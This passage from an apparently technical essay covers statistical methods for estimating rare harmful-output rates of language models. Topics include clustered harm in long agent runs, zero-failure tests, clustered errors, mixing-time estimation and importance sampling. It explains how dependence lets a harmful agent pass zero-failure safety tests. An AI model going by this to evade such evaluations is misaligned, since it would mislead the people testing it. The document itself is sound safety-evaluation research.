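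Jiang and colleagues also published their own inequality, which has the best possible variance term, $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$. It too requires about 26 million turns for A and B. The better variance term makes little difference for a rare event because more than half of the requirement comes from a second term, which depends on the largest possible value of an observation.

Huang and Li (2024) suggest in *Bernstein-type inequalities for Markov chains and Markov processes* that that proof may also have a gap. One step uses a theorem about powers of operators that holds over the complex numbers but can fail over the real numbers, which the rest of the argument seems to use. Huang and Li give a simpler proof of a different inequality, which covers every finite irreducible chain and allows any starting distribution with a suitably bounded density relative to the stationary one. They acknowledge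 that this inequality can be weaker when the error of interest is much smaller than the standard deviation, and the standard deviation is much smaller than the largest possible value. Rare harm meets both conditions, and for A and B the inequality would require about 2.7 billion turns.

### How long until the next harmful output

In an irreducible chain, the average number of steps between visits to a state is one divided by its stationary probability, a fact used in the first section. Kac (1947), in *On the notion of recurrence in discrete stochastic processes*, proved this formula for stationary processes in general, not only Markov chains. After a harmful output, the average wait for the next one is $1/r$, which is 10,100 turns for A and 10,002 for B.

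The formula holds if and only if the probability of $n$ harmless turns in a row shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. *Random Times and Their Properties*, lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, proves this and gives the example of a chain with two parts that it cannot move between. The first section described a similar case, in which one conversation in twenty is pressured throughout and the rest are never pressured. The overall rate of 5 in 100,000 suggests an average wait of 20,000 turns between harmful outputs, but they can occur only in pressured conversations, where the average wait is 1,000 turns.

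Even when the formula holds, the average wait can be far from almost every actual wait. After a harmful output from B, there is a 90% chance of another before the drift ends, on average 1.9 turns later. Otherwise the agent returns to the ordinary regime, and the next harmful output is about 105,000 turns away. For A, the chance of another during the same drift is only 16%, and the wait from the ordinary regime is about 12,000 turns.

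Kac discusses an older definition, by the physicist Smoluchowski, that doesn't count an event as a recurrence if it immediately follows another. It measures the average length of an unbroken block of harmless turns. For B this is about 19,000 turns, still far below 105,000, because a harmless turn often separates two harmful ones within the same stretch. To find how often a new stretch begins, a tester has to count the stretches directly.

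### Clusters and the extremal index

A cluster is the set of harmful outputs in one drifted stretch. After the first harmful turn, the stretch lasts another 19 turns on average, each harmful with probability $h$. The average cluster therefore contains $1+19h$ harmful outputs, which is 1.19 for A and 10.5 for B.

The theory of extreme events describes clustering by the extremal index, $\theta$. *Invariance properties of limiting point processes and applications to clusters of extremes* (Janßen and Segers, 2022) defines it as the probability that an event is the last in its cluster. It is 0.84 for A and 0.095 for B. According to *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019), Leadbetter showed in 1983 that the average cluster size approaches $1/\theta$ as the event becomes rarer, and Hsing showed in 1987 that separate clusters can be treated as independent in that limit. A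 and B are close to this limit because their bad stretches last about 20 turns and are thousands of turns apart.

As *Inference for the limiting cluster size distribution of extreme values* (2008) explains, the clusters then arrive as a Poisson process whose intensity is $\theta$ times that of independent events. A sample of $n$ turns should contain about $\theta nr$ clusters, so the probability that it contains no harmful output is

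$$\Pr(\text{no harmful output in } n \text{ turns})\approx e^{-\theta nr}.$$

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful output, $n$ must be about $3/(\theta r)$. That is 30,000 turns if the turns are independent, about 36,000 for A, and 315,000 for B.

Dependence between turns can make a harmful agent more likely to pass the zero-failure test. Suppose a tester wants to reject any agent with a rate of 1 in 10,000 or more, and requires 30,000 harmless turns in a row. If turns were independent, an agent exactly at the limit would pass 5% of the time. A would pass about 8% of the time, and B 75%.

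The table brings the figures together.

| | Independent turns | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cluster size | 1 | 1.19 | 10.5 |
| Turns for a 95% chance of one harmful output | 30,000 | 36,000 | 315,000 |
| Variance inflation | 1 | 1.37 | 20 |
| Turns for an estimate within ±50% | 154,000 | 211,000 | 3.1 million |
| Turns for the same precision by a Bernstein guarantee | 344,000 | 26 million | 26 million |

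For B, the penalty for seeing one harmful output is a factor of 10.5, but the penalty for estimating the rate is a factor of 20. Janßen and Segers's distinction between a typical cluster and an inspected one explains the difference. A typical cluster is picked at random from a list of clusters. An inspected cluster is the one around an event picked at random, so it tends to be larger, by the same inspection paradox that makes a random turn likely to lie in a long conversation. If $C$ is the size of a typical cluster, the average size of an inspected one is

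$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[C^2]}{\mathbb{E}[C]} .$$

For rare harm, the variance inflation is almost exactly the average size of an inspected cluster, because the sum $1+2\sum\rho_k$ counts a harmful output together with the others expected on either side of it. The inspected size is 1.38 for A and 20 for B. The chance of seeing at least one harmful output depends only on the number of clusters, so the typical cluster size determines how much dependence raises the sample needed to see one. The precision of an estimated rate also falls when clusters vary in size, because one large cluster can dominate the count.

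The two penalties would be equal if every cluster had the same size. Suppose instead that 80% of an agent's clusters contain one harmful output and 20% contain 16. The typical size, averaged over clusters, is 4, and the inspected size, averaged over harmful outputs, is 13. The tester would need a sample 4 times as large as with independent outputs to see a harmful output, and 13 times as large to estimate the rate.

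The average cluster size does not always equal $1/\theta$ in the limit as the event gets rarer. Abadi, Freitas and Freitas (2018), in *Dynamical counterexamples regarding the Extremal Index*, construct processes in which the same rare event arises in two ways, one of which produces ever longer clusters as the event gets rarer. They also prove that the relation holds before the limit for any ergodic process. Testers always work before the limit, because the event they test for has a fixed rarity.

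### Fresh starts

The calculations so far assume that the agent starts in its stationary distribution. A new conversation usually starts in the ordinary regime instead. Suppose that the context is ordinary before the first reply and can drift from the first turn onwards. At turn $t$, the chance that it is drifted is $\pi(1-\lambda^t)$, so the average rate over a conversation of $L$ turns is

$$r\,\Big[1-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\lambda^t\Big].$$

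For both agents, the results are as follows.

| Turns per conversation | Rate per turn, as a share of the stationary rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 50 | 65% |
| 100 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

A test made of ten-turn conversations would therefore find about 2.4 harmful outputs per 100,000 turns, compared with a stationary rate of about 10.

The powers of $\lambda$ sum to about 19, so each fresh start removes at most 19 turns' worth of harm. This is negligible in one unbroken run of 3.1 million turns, but in a test made of ten-turn conversations, each conversation loses 7.6 of its ten turns' worth of harm.

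Restarting also breaks up clusters, since a bad stretch can't continue past the end of a conversation. Within ten-turn conversations, dependence inflates the variance by a factor of only about 1.05 for A and 3.7 for B. But the lower rate requires more data. Estimating it to within ±50% now takes about 680,000 turns (68,000 conversations) from A and 2.4 million turns (240,000 conversations) from B.

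Paulin shows that an unrepresentative start raises the probability of a large error by at most the total variation distance between the starting distribution and the stationary one. For an ordinary start, this distance is the long-run share of drifted turns, so the error probability rises from 5% to at most 6% for A and hardly changes for B. For a start in the drifted regime, the distance is close to 1, which is too large for this bound to be useful. Another of Paulin's bounds still applies, but it would raise the Bernstein requirement from 26 million turns to about 81 million for A and 109 million for B.

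The usual remedy is burn-in, which means discarding the first part of a run. After 200 discarded turns, the distance is below 0.004% for both agents from either start. Burn-in is standard in Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples from a complicated distribution by running a chain with that stationary distribution. *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?* (Margossian and Gelman, 2023) describes the usual procedure as a warm-up phase that mainly reduces bias, followed by a sampling phase that reduces variance. *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Geyer, 1992) argues for a single long run, which needs only one burn-in.

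In that setting, the goal is to estimate the stationary distribution, and the starting point is just an artifact of the method. In a deployed service, the starting point can be part of what users experience. If they hold ten-turn conversations that each begin afresh, they see 2.4 harmful outputs per 100,000 turns, which is the rate the company needs. Discarding the first 200 turns would remove every turn that users see, and reporting the stationary rate would overstate the harm about fourfold.

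A company that runs the same model as an agent in one unbroken context needs the stationary rate of 10 per 100,000. A test of ten-turn conversations would understate that company's rate of harmful outputs by the same factor. A service with both short conversations and long agent runs has to test each at its real length and weight the two rates by their shares of all turns.

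## Measuring dependence when the mixing time is unknown

The corrections in the previous section depend on how long bad stretches last and how much harm each one contains. A tester rarely knows either in advance, but can often do without them by sorting outputs into groups that are independent of one another, such as prompts, conversations or user accounts, and measuring how much the groups differ. This works whatever form the dependence takes inside a group. However, the method needs some harmful outputs, and a test for rare harm may produce none.

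### Counting groups instead of outputs

Suppose a tester takes 20 replies to each of 1,000 prompts and finds 40 harmful ones, four from each of ten prompts. The estimated rate is 0.2%. If all 20,000 replies were independent, its standard error would be 0.03%. The clustered standard error drops that assumption. With $n$ outputs in total, $m_c$ outputs in group $c$, $H_c$ of them harmful, and an estimated rate $\hat r$, it is

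$$\text{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\big(H_c-m_c\hat r\big)^2}.$$

Each bracket compares the number of harmful outputs in one group with the number expected if all groups were alike. In the example, the standard error is 0.063%, twice the naive figure, so the 95% interval is 0.08% to 0.32% instead of 0.14% to 0.26%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for any benchmark whose questions come in related sets. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error for Anthropic's models was 3.05 times the naive error, which treats questions as independent. Precision grows with the square root of the sample size, so DROP's 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same maths questions in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading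 test.

For planning, a simpler formula is enough. If every group has $m$ outputs and any two outputs in a group have correlation $\rho$, grouping multiplies the variance of the estimated rate by the design effect,

$$1+(m-1)\rho .$$

With $m=20$ and $\rho=0.05$, the design effect is 1.95, so 20,000 replies give about as much information as 10,300 independent ones. Real correlations can be much higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation was 0.258 and the design effect 5.90, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones.

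For rare harm, $\rho$ has a simple meaning. Let $h$ be the chance that a reply to a given prompt is harmful, which varies from prompt to prompt and averages $r$. Then

$$\rho=\frac{\mathbb{E}[h^2]-r^2}{r-r^2}\approx\frac{\mathbb{E}[h^2]}{\mathbb{E}[h]},$$

and the last fraction is the probability that a second reply to a prompt is harmful, given that the first one was.

The groups must be independent of each other. If one user's conversations resemble each other, the tester should group by account, which also handles dependence within each conversation. Larger groups are more likely to be independent, but there are fewer of them, and the interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side is reliable only with many groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that such intervals fail in small clustered samples, and describes an alternative in which each group has its own success rate,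 drawn from a beta distribution. When harm is rare, even a large sample can be small in this sense, because only the groups that contain harm provide much information about the variance, and the example above has ten such groups.

The tester can also resample whole groups, drawing them at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original sample, then recalculating the rate. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the rate varies. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) did this with 600 prompts, each answered by six models. Resampling individual replies would treat them as independent. In *Who Gets Named*, that mistake made the intervals about a third too narrow.

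Grouping can also help the tester. When two models answer the same prompts, differences between prompts affect both and largely cancel out of the comparison. *Who Gets Named* points out that applying the design effect to such a comparison would correct in the wrong direction.

An agent that works for weeks in one context produces a single long trace with no natural groups. The tester can cut it into equal blocks to use as groups, a method known as batch means. The blocks must be much longer than the bad stretches, or a stretch will often spill over into the next block. Agent B in the previous section, whose bad stretches last about 20 turns, has a true variance inflation of 20. Blocks of 10 turns would give an average estimate of about 4.8, blocks of 100 turns 16, and blocks of 1,000 turns 19.6. A tester who doesn't know the right length can keep doubling it until the estimate stops rising.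 The estimate will still be rough, because 3.1 million turns of Agent B contain only about 30 bad stretches with any harm.

### Many prompts once or few prompts often

With $N$ prompts and $m$ replies to each, the variance of the estimated rate is

$$\frac1N\Big(V_{\text{between}}+\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{m}\Big),$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of $h$ across prompts, and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance of single verdicts on a fixed prompt. More repeats shrink only the second term. If the total number of replies $T=Nm$ is fixed, the expression becomes $(mV_{\text{between}}+V_{\text{within}})/T$, which is smallest at $m=1$. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different statistic, on the condition that new prompts cost nothing. Replayed traffic comes close to meeting that condition, because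 the log already contains millions of prompts.

Red-team prompts do cost something. If a new prompt costs as much as $k$ graded replies, the best number of repeats is

$$m=\sqrt{k\,\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{V_{\text{between}}}}=\sqrt{k\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}} .$$

For $k=10$ and $\rho=0.05$, that is about 14 replies per prompt, which reaches a given precision at about a quarter of the cost of one reply per prompt. For $\rho=0.5$, it is three.

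In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) argues for far more repeats, because a model that refuses a request three times may comply later. The main experiment used about 225 prompts and took up to 100 replies to each. This is an inefficient way to estimate a rate over many prompts, because the replies to one prompt are never worth more than $1/\rho$ independent ones. If $\rho$ were 0.5, the full 22,500 replies would be worth about 446 independent ones.

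The same ceiling applies when a grader rates the same item repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times on a test set called VerifyBench. The correlation between ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

Repeats are more useful for comparing two models on a fixed set of questions. The comparison cancels most of the variation between questions, leaving mostly randomness in the answers, which repeats can average away. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found this pattern on most benchmarks. In one comparison on 500 coding problems, the standard error from the choice of problems was about a sixth of that from randomness in the answers. For a single model's score, differences between questions can be the larger source of variance.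 On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance to them. Its planning method therefore uses the budget for new questions until they run out, and only then for new wordings.

Lowering the temperature also reduces randomness, but it changes the model under test and can make the estimate less precise. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1. This triples the variance between questions, which repeating the questions can't reduce.

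### When the test finds no harm

If no output is harmful, every $H_c$ is zero, so the clustered standard error is also zero. The data then contain no information about $\rho$ for the harmful event, although the conclusion depends heavily on $\rho$.

Suppose that 15,000 prompts with 20 replies each produce 300,000 harmless replies. For a given $\rho$, the case in which harm is hardest to detect is the one where a share $r/\rho$ of prompts can produce harm, and each of these does so with probability $\rho$ per reply. A set of $m$ replies then contains harm with probability

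$$\frac{r}{\rho}\Big[1-(1-\rho)^m\Big].$$

Setting the expected number of affected prompts to 3, as in the rule of three, gives the rate that the test can exclude with 95% confidence.

| Chance that a second reply is also harmful ($\rho$) | Upper limit on the rate per reply |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 64,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 5,000 |

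A cautious tester would report the last row, which needs no assumption about $\rho$ because it counts each prompt only once. Taking one reply to each of 300,000 independent prompts would instead give a limit of 1 in 100,000 whatever $\rho$ is.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against the common shortcut of dividing the sample size by the design effect and putting the result into an exact binomial interval, because the design effect describes variance, not the chance of a clean sample. With $\rho=0.05$, the shortcut gives a limit of 1 in 51,000, which is looser than necessary because even the least favourable case gives 1 in 64,000. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the chance of harm on each prompt follows a beta distribution. This model gives a limit of about 1 in 70,000, but that limit holds only if the beta distribution is the right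 shape.

Any row between the first and the last needs a value of $\rho$ from another source. A tester could estimate it from a milder event, such as replies that are borderline but not harmful. These are common enough to count, but their correlation may be quite different. Suppose a model is slightly rude in 5% of its replies, whatever the prompt, but gives dangerous instructions only on a few prompts, where it does so half the time. Then $\rho$ is about 0 for rudeness and 0.5 for dangerous instructions. A tester who used the first figure would claim a limit ten times too strict. Kaur makes a similar point about medicine, where a substitute measure supports claims about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned.

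A milder event is a better guide to how long a bad stretch lasts, if the same stretches cause both kinds of output. It still does not show how much serious harm each stretch contains. Agents A and B in the previous section stay drifted for equally long, but their variance inflations are 1.37 and 20.

A tester can also have the grader give every reply a risk score between 0 and 1, and calculate the correlation of the scores. This uses every reply, but nearly all of them are harmless, so the result mostly reflects how harmless replies resemble one another. Counting the replies above several thresholds and calculating $\rho$ at each threshold can help. If $\rho$ increases with the threshold, its value for real harm is probably higher still.

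Since $\rho$ is the chance of a second harmful reply, the most direct substitute is to measure that chance on an earlier model. A tester can take prompts that drew harmful replies from that model in ordinary use, run each one on it again many times, and record how often the harm recurs. This also assumes that the new model fails about as consistently as the earlier one, which may not be true.

Published results seldom include the figures needed to measure dependence. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. That gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 responses. It does report that about half the responses to one of the four prompts were harmful, which suggests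 that responses to the same prompt are highly correlated.

### Estimating the mixing time from one trace

Mathematicians have studied how much data it takes to estimate the mixing time. Hsu and colleagues consider an observer who sees the state of a finite reversible chain at every step. They count the transitions between each pair of states, arrange the counts in a symmetric matrix and calculate the spectral gap from its eigenvalues. A small gap is hard to distinguish from zero, so a refined version of the method uses only every second step, then every fourth, and so on, until the gap of the thinned chain is large enough to measure well.

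Ignoring logarithmic factors, a trace whose length is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\pi_{\min}}$$

is enough to estimate the gap $\gamma$ to within a constant factor, where $\pi_{\min}$ is the long-run share of the rarest state. At that length the chain visits even its rarest state about $1/\gamma$ times. For agent B, with a gap of 0.05 and a drifted share of 0.02%, this comes to 100,000 turns before constants and logarithms.

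Hsu and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in general. For any probability $p$ below 1/4 and any method that sees at most $1/(4p)$ steps, there is a two-state chain on which the method's estimate of the gap is wrong by at least 1/8 with probability at least 3/8. This chain has a gap of at least 1/2, and its rarer state has probability at least $p$. A trace this short may never reach the rarer state. They also show that when a chain has $d$ states that are all about equally common, a method needs on the order of $d\log(d)/\gamma$ steps. Since $\pi_{\min}$ is then close to $1/d$, this matches what their method achieves, apart from logarithms.

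The estimate also needs a margin of error, but the first version of the method gives one that depends on $\gamma$ and $\pi_{\min}$, which are themselves unknown. Hsu and colleagues explain in an earlier version of their paper that such a margin can never rule out a gap of zero. They instead estimate the transitions out of each state separately, because the precision of those estimates depends only on how often the chain visited that state. This gives the first interval for the mixing time that is computed from the data alone and is valid for a trace of any finite length. The usual diagnostics in Markov chain Monte Carlo are guaranteed only in the limit of an infinitely long trace.

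Non-reversible chains are harder because small errors in the counts can greatly shift the eigenvalues of a non-symmetric matrix. With standard tools, the interval's width shrinks only as $n^{-1/(2d)}$, where $d$ is the number of states, so halving it for ten states would take about a million times as much data. Wolfer and Kontorovich later avoided this slow rate by estimating the pseudo spectral gap instead.

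### What the 2026 impossibility result rules out

The worst starting state determines the mixing time, however rarely the chain visits that state. The average mixing time weights each starting state by the share of time the chain spends there in the long run, so it can be much shorter. Wolfer and Alquier showed how to estimate the average mixing time from one trace. Judd and Esposito (2026), in *On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time*, proved that Wolfer and Alquier's method is close to the best possible.

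The paper gives minimum trace lengths and, despite its title, does not show that the task is impossible. With a trace shorter than the minimum, no single method can keep its probability of failure under a chosen level for every chain in the class. A method may still succeed on many chains, and a longer trace removes the obstacle. The result assumes that the observer can't restart the chain, and it is about estimating the average mixing time, not the rate of harm.

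The paper's contribution is to show how the minimum grows, and the numbers themselves are modest. One bound contains a constant of about $9\times10^{16}$ in its denominator, so for ordinary mixing times it requires no more than a couple of steps. Another is more informative. For a relative tolerance of $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability of $\delta$, it requires about

$$\frac{t_{\text{mix}}}{1320\,\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{4\delta}$$

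steps, or about 12 mixing times for $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $\delta=5\%$. The paper also proves that the minimum grows with the number of pairs of states between which the chain can move, but only for tolerances finer than about one in a million.

The average mixing time is the wrong measure of dependence when harm is rare. Agent B spends 99.98% of its time in the ordinary regime, so its average distance from the stationary distribution is only 0.0004 before its first step. That is already below the usual threshold of 1/4, so its average mixing time is zero, yet dependence multiplies the variance of its estimated rate by 20.

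### Why this theory doesn't reach language models

If the states are full contexts, the token chain described earlier has about $d = 10^{500{,}000}$ states. The rarest state has a share of at most $1/d$, so the required trace is at least $d$ steps long. A tester can return a language model to any saved context as often as desired. Hsu and colleagues note that such restarts make the problem much easier, but the number needed still grows with the number of states, so they don't help enough. Having the model's weights doesn't solve the problem in general either. The weights are in effect a compact description of an enormous chain's transition probabilities, and Hsu and colleagues cite results showing that many diagnostic problems for chains described this way are computationally hard, at least in the worst case.

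A tester therefore has to group contexts under a few labels, but the sequence of labels may not be a Markov chain. It is guaranteed to be one only if all contexts with the same label have the same probability of moving to each other label. When these probabilities differ, the error can be large.

Suppose a service alternates between two hidden regimes, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching at each turn. In one regime 1% of replies are borderline, and in the other 20%. A tester labels each reply as borderline or not and fits a two-state Markov chain to the labels. In the fitted chain, the probability of a borderline reply is 19.1% after another borderline reply and 9.5% after an ordinary one. The correlation between labels in this chain dies out almost at once, so its variance inflation is 1.2. The true figure is 97, because each regime lasts 1,000 turns on average and the previous label gives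 little information about the regime. Batch means with blocks of many thousands of turns would come close to 97, since they don't assume that the labels form a Markov chain.

No method can detect a regime that the trace never enters. If a harmful regime begins once in a million turns, a trace of 100,000 turns has a 90% chance of missing it. The clustered errors, the batch means and the estimated gap would then be the same as if the regime did not exist. If the tester lists a state in advance and it never appears, Hsu and colleagues' estimator returns a gap of zero, correctly showing that the mixing time could be anything. It can't do this for a state that nobody listed. When the tester knows about a regime, they can restart the model in that context and measure how long it takes to recover.

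### Priors on dependence in software testing

Software engineers faced the same difficulty when a program's failures came in clusters. Chen and Mills (1996) modelled successive runs as a two-state chain of passes and failures. Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000) used a Markov renewal process, which also lets run durations vary. Salako and Zhao (2022) report in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that Chen and Mills found that positive correlation raises the upper limit on the failure rate, though mild correlation changes it little.

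Salako and Zhao use a still older model of this kind, by Klotz. It has two parameters, the failure rate $r$ and the chance $c$ that one failure immediately follows another. Runs are independent if $c=r$. The probability that $n$ runs all pass is

$$(1-r)\Big(1-\frac{(1-c)\,r}{1-r}\Big)^{n-1}\approx e^{-(1-c)nr}.$$

A zero-failure test therefore needs about $1/(1-c)$ times as many runs, or 3 million instead of 300,000 if $c=0.9$. If $c=1$, the system either fails every time or never fails, so the probability of seeing no failures is $1-r$ for any $n$. With $r=1/10{,}000$, the system would pass a test of any length with probability 0.9999.

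A tester cannot estimate $c$ directly from a clean test, so Salako and Zhao's *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) makes $c$ part of the prior belief. The tester states only a few beliefs, such as a 5% probability that runs are positively dependent. The reported confidence is the lowest that results from any prior distribution consistent with those beliefs.

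The table applies this approach to a tester who wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Before testing, the tester is 75% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000. In the last column, the tester is instead 75% sure that the system never fails.

| Clean runs | Confidence if runs are certainly independent | With a 5% belief in positive dependence | With the same 5% belief, if the system may be perfect |
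|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 35,000 | 98.6% | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% | 94% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% | 94% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 94% |

In the third column, more clean runs eventually reduce confidence. Even a good system with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would probably have failed at least once in a million independent runs. The only explanation that remains likely is a system just worse than the limit with $c=1$, which almost always passes. If the system could be perfect, that would explain the clean runs equally well, and confidence would level off at a ceiling of $\theta/(\theta+(1-b)\phi)$, where $\theta$ is the prior confidence in perfection, $\phi$ is the belief in positive dependence and $b$ is the limit.

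Very small doubts about independence can matter. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 clean runs gave a 99% upper limit on the failure rate of 4.7 in 100,000 under independence. A 0.35% prior belief in positive dependence raised the limit to 1 in 10, about 2,000 times higher. Belief in negative dependence, where failures tend to be followed by passes, made almost no difference to the limit when all runs were clean.

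A few failures can help, because a mixture of passes and failures rules out $c=1$. Confidence can then approach certainty, although each failure greatly increases the number of clean runs required, and consecutive failures increase it more than isolated ones. Failures help only if the prior belief in dependence is weak enough. If the tester believes in positive dependence at least as strongly as in the system's reliability, and all the failures are isolated, the guaranteed confidence stays at zero.

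These results are worst cases, and the Klotz model is crude. It lets each run depend only on the one before, but harmless turns often separate the harmful ones in B's clusters, so it describes those clusters poorly. A language model answering independently drawn conversations is also unlikely to be harmful either always or never. But Salako and Zhao give more ordinary reasons why a bad system might pass every test, such as unusually easy test cases or a check that misses failures. Both can happen with language models, and extra clean conversations are no evidence against either. Planting known harmful conversations in the sample tests the grader directly, and drawing the sample from real traffic makes it less likely that the cases are too easy.

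## Estimating rates too small to count directly

Direct counting takes about 3 million independent samples, none of them harmful, to show that a rate is below one in a million. Other methods need fewer samples because they either make harmful outputs more common before measuring them or measure a more common event and extrapolate. Most of these methods estimate $h$, the chance that a model's reply to one particular prompt is harmful, rather than the rate across all the prompts users send.

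### Rare harm on a single prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. For each request, they generated one reply by always taking the most probable token and 10,000 replies by random sampling. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply.

| Model | One reply per request | 10,000 replies per request |
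|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Part of the increase may come from the grader, which was also a model. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless replies. The exercise also took more than 3 million replies per model, too many to repeat for every new version.

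### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can estimate the same probabilities from fewer replies. The tester samples replies from a proposal, an altered version of the target model that produces harmful replies more often, and weights each reply to correct for the alteration. This is the same principle as reweighting a skewed sample of prompts, applied to replies.

For a fixed prompt, let $p(y)$ be the probability that the target model writes reply $y$, and $q(y)$ the probability that the proposal does. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if the grader marks $y$ as harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

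$$h=\sum_y p(y)\,g(y)=\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,g(y),\qquad \hat h=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,g(y_i),$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are replies from the proposal. The estimate $\hat h$ is correct on average if the proposal can produce every harmful reply that the target can. Its variance is

$$\frac1n\Big(\sum_y\frac{p(y)^2}{q(y)}\,g(y)-h^2\Big).$$

The ideal proposal is $q^*(y)=p(y)\,g(y)/h$, which produces only harmful replies, in the same relative proportions as under the target. Every weight equals $h$, so the variance is zero and a single reply gives the exact answer. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because calculating it requires knowing $h$, the rate being estimated. The practical aim is a proposal that makes harmful replies common without changing their relative proportions.

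Suppose the target's harmful replies to a prompt take two forms. It produces form A once in a million replies and form B nine times in a million, so $h$ is 10 per million. The table shows what a tester would find from 1,000 replies with three proposals.

| Proposal | Chance of A | Chance of B | Weight of A | Weight of B | Estimate of $h$, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the mix | 2% | 18% | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | About 10 |
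| Rarely produces B | 20% | 0.01% | 0.000005 | 0.09 | About 1 in 90% of tests, 91 or more in the rest |
| Never produces B | 20% | 0 | 0.000005 | none | About 1 |

The proposal that keeps the mix gives a standard error of about 6%, which direct sampling would need 25 million replies to match. The proposal that never produces B gives an estimate ten times too low. The proposal that rarely produces B gives estimates that are correct on average, but only because an occasional huge weight offsets many low estimates.

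Neither failure is usually visible in the data. In most tests, the tester would see about 200 harmful replies of form A with nearly equal weights and calculate a standard error of 6% around a wrong estimate. A common safeguard is to draw some replies from the target. If a tenth of them come from the target and the weights account for this, no weight can exceed 10. But form B would then appear only about once in a million replies, so a test of 1,000 would still miss it.

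The weights are less even for long replies because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. Suppose the logarithms of these ratios are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 200 tokens, the logarithm of the weight has a variance of $200\times0.2^2=8$. If it is roughly normal, the effective sample size falls by a factor of $e^8$, so 3,000 harmful replies give about as much precision as one. The proposal therefore has to stay close to the target. Angell and colleagues estimate which of a family of candidates is closest to the ideal proposal and use that one.

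With this method, they matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary replies using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. This check is limited because a request with $h$ of 1 in 10,000 produces only about one harmful reply in 10,000, and the comparison left out requests that produced none. Some of their estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion, which is too small to confirm by direct sampling. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

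Even an accurate $h$ applies only to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harm. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about 1 in a million for the original to 19% for the most harmful rewording. Direct sampling confirmed the general pattern. On 100 requests with 100 replies each, Phi-4 replied harmfully at least once to 5% of the originals and 31% of the worst rewordings. A tester who measured only the original wording could therefore badly underestimate how often the model replies harmfully when many users make the same request in their own words.

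### Extrapolating between two models

Logit-path extrapolation, a method from 2026, also uses a less safe version of the model but avoids weights. At each token, it blends the two models' probabilities. If $p_1$ is the model under test and $p_0$ the less safe one, the blend gives token $u$ the probability

$$p_\alpha(u)\;\propto\;p_1(u)^{\alpha}\,p_0(u)^{1-\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha=1$ the blend is the model under test. The tester measures the rate of harm at smaller values of $\alpha$, where harmful outputs are common enough to count, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate. Suppose the rate is 10% at $\alpha=0.4$, 3.2% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.6. It falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in $\alpha$, so the line gives a rate of 1 in 10,000 at $\alpha=1$. If the true slope were 10% steeper, with the same 3.2% rate at $\alpha=0.5$, the rate at $\alpha=1$ would be lower by a factor of 1.8.

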